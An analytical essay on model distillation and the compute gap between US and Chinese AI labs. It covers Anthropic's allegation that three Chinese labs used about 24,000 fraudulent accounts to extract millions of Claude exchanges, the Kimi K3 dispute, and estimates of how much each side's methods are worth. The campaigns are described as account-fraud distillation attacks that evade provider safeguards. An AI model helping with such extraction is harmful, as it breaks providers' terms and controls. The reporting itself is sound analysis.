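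The training data came to about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on it for one pass takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. Alibaba had already pre-trained the base model. If it used as much text as it did for the 72-billion-parameter model, pre-training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as all of R1's training. So distillation added most of R1's reasoning ability with very little compute, but to a base model that had taken a lot of compute to build.

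Ho writes in a footnote that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities for every token, which customers can't normally see. DeepSeek's own paper instead describes ordinary training on about 800,000 written examples. A rival could collect such examples through an API if it could see the model's reasoning.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

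Ho uses an estimate by Nathan Lambert of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which allows a comparison with the R1 experiment.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Compared with the R1-to-Qwen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4x |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5x |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33x |

On these figures, MiniMax and Moonshot could have learned a good deal from Claude. DeepSeek's total is small, though Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which needs less text. We can't tell from exchange counts how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since the company supports export controls and argues that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

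In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin had already denied similar claims and credited original changes to the model's architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

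The public evidence about K3 is mixed. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked this up through distillation or from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims.

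ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) notes doubts that Moonshot could have distilled much from Fable in the 15 days between its release on 1 July and K3's preview. But Anthropic had first released Fable in June, before the US government had it withdrawn, and a final round of training on its answers need not take long. Still, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance, according to 李.

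K3's weaknesses might also be a sign of distillation, though this is speculative. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which K3 averaged 32.2% at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers, which exclude advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. But K3 may equally have had little training on these tasks, or have been several months behind in an area where the leaders had just improved sharply.

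Blocking distillation is a better test of how much followers depend on it. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation campaigns, and it and OpenAI have both described measures to stop them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources who say these safeguards slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and one who says they partly explain why Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. If so, distillation was part of the reason the lag was short in earlier years.

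The effect of the safeguards will now be harder to isolate, because a US rule that came into force on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects the safeguards to affect updates to existing models sooner, and the chip rule to affect the big pre-training runs. If he is right, the timing of each kind of release could help separate the two causes.

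### Closing a tenfold gap in compute

In an essay, Ho asks whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling rival models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps its rivals.

He doubts that copying rivals' methods brings a tenfold benefit. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish. He cites an economic estimate that when firms with related technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. The estimate isn't directly comparable, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit as large as tenfold.

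Distillation is the most promising way for followers to catch up, because only they gain from a stronger teacher. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho "weakly" guesses from such examples that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning, and the leaders can keep their best models private. He concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he says his evidence is limited and another breakthrough like reasoning models could change his conclusion.

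The opposing view is that scarcity makes small labs inventive. A failed experiment costs far more on a giant training run, so rich labs may keep to proven methods while poor ones have to look for savings. DeepSeek developed a way to compress a model's record of earlier text and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Moonshot says K3's architecture scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, and that with a new optimiser, training on 20 trillion tokens achieves what would normally take 40 trillion. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size.

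These are the companies' own claims, and though plausible, they don't show that small labs are improving faster than large ones. K2 came out a year before K3, and 2.5x in a year is less than the 3.4x that Mertens and colleagues found for typical models, although Moonshot's figure covers only the architecture. Ho also points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

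Epoch AI's measured gap of 8 points on the ECI allows a rough check on both views. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on the ECI and 1.05 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so 8 points is about 0.35 units. With the usual slope, the best closed models have exp(0.35/0.168), or about 8 times, the effective compute of the best open-weight models. If the closed models used ten times the training compute, the open-weight developers' methods were about 1.25 times as efficient (10/8).

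That 1.25x includes whatever the followers gained from distillation. If distillation saved them a factor of three, the closed labs' own methods were ahead by 3/1.25, or 2.4x.

The tenfold difference in training compute is the weakest input. Epoch AI's table lists 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a ratio of 11, but it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative and has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. If the difference were fivefold, the closed labs' lead in methods would be 4.8x, and if it were twentyfold, 1.2x.
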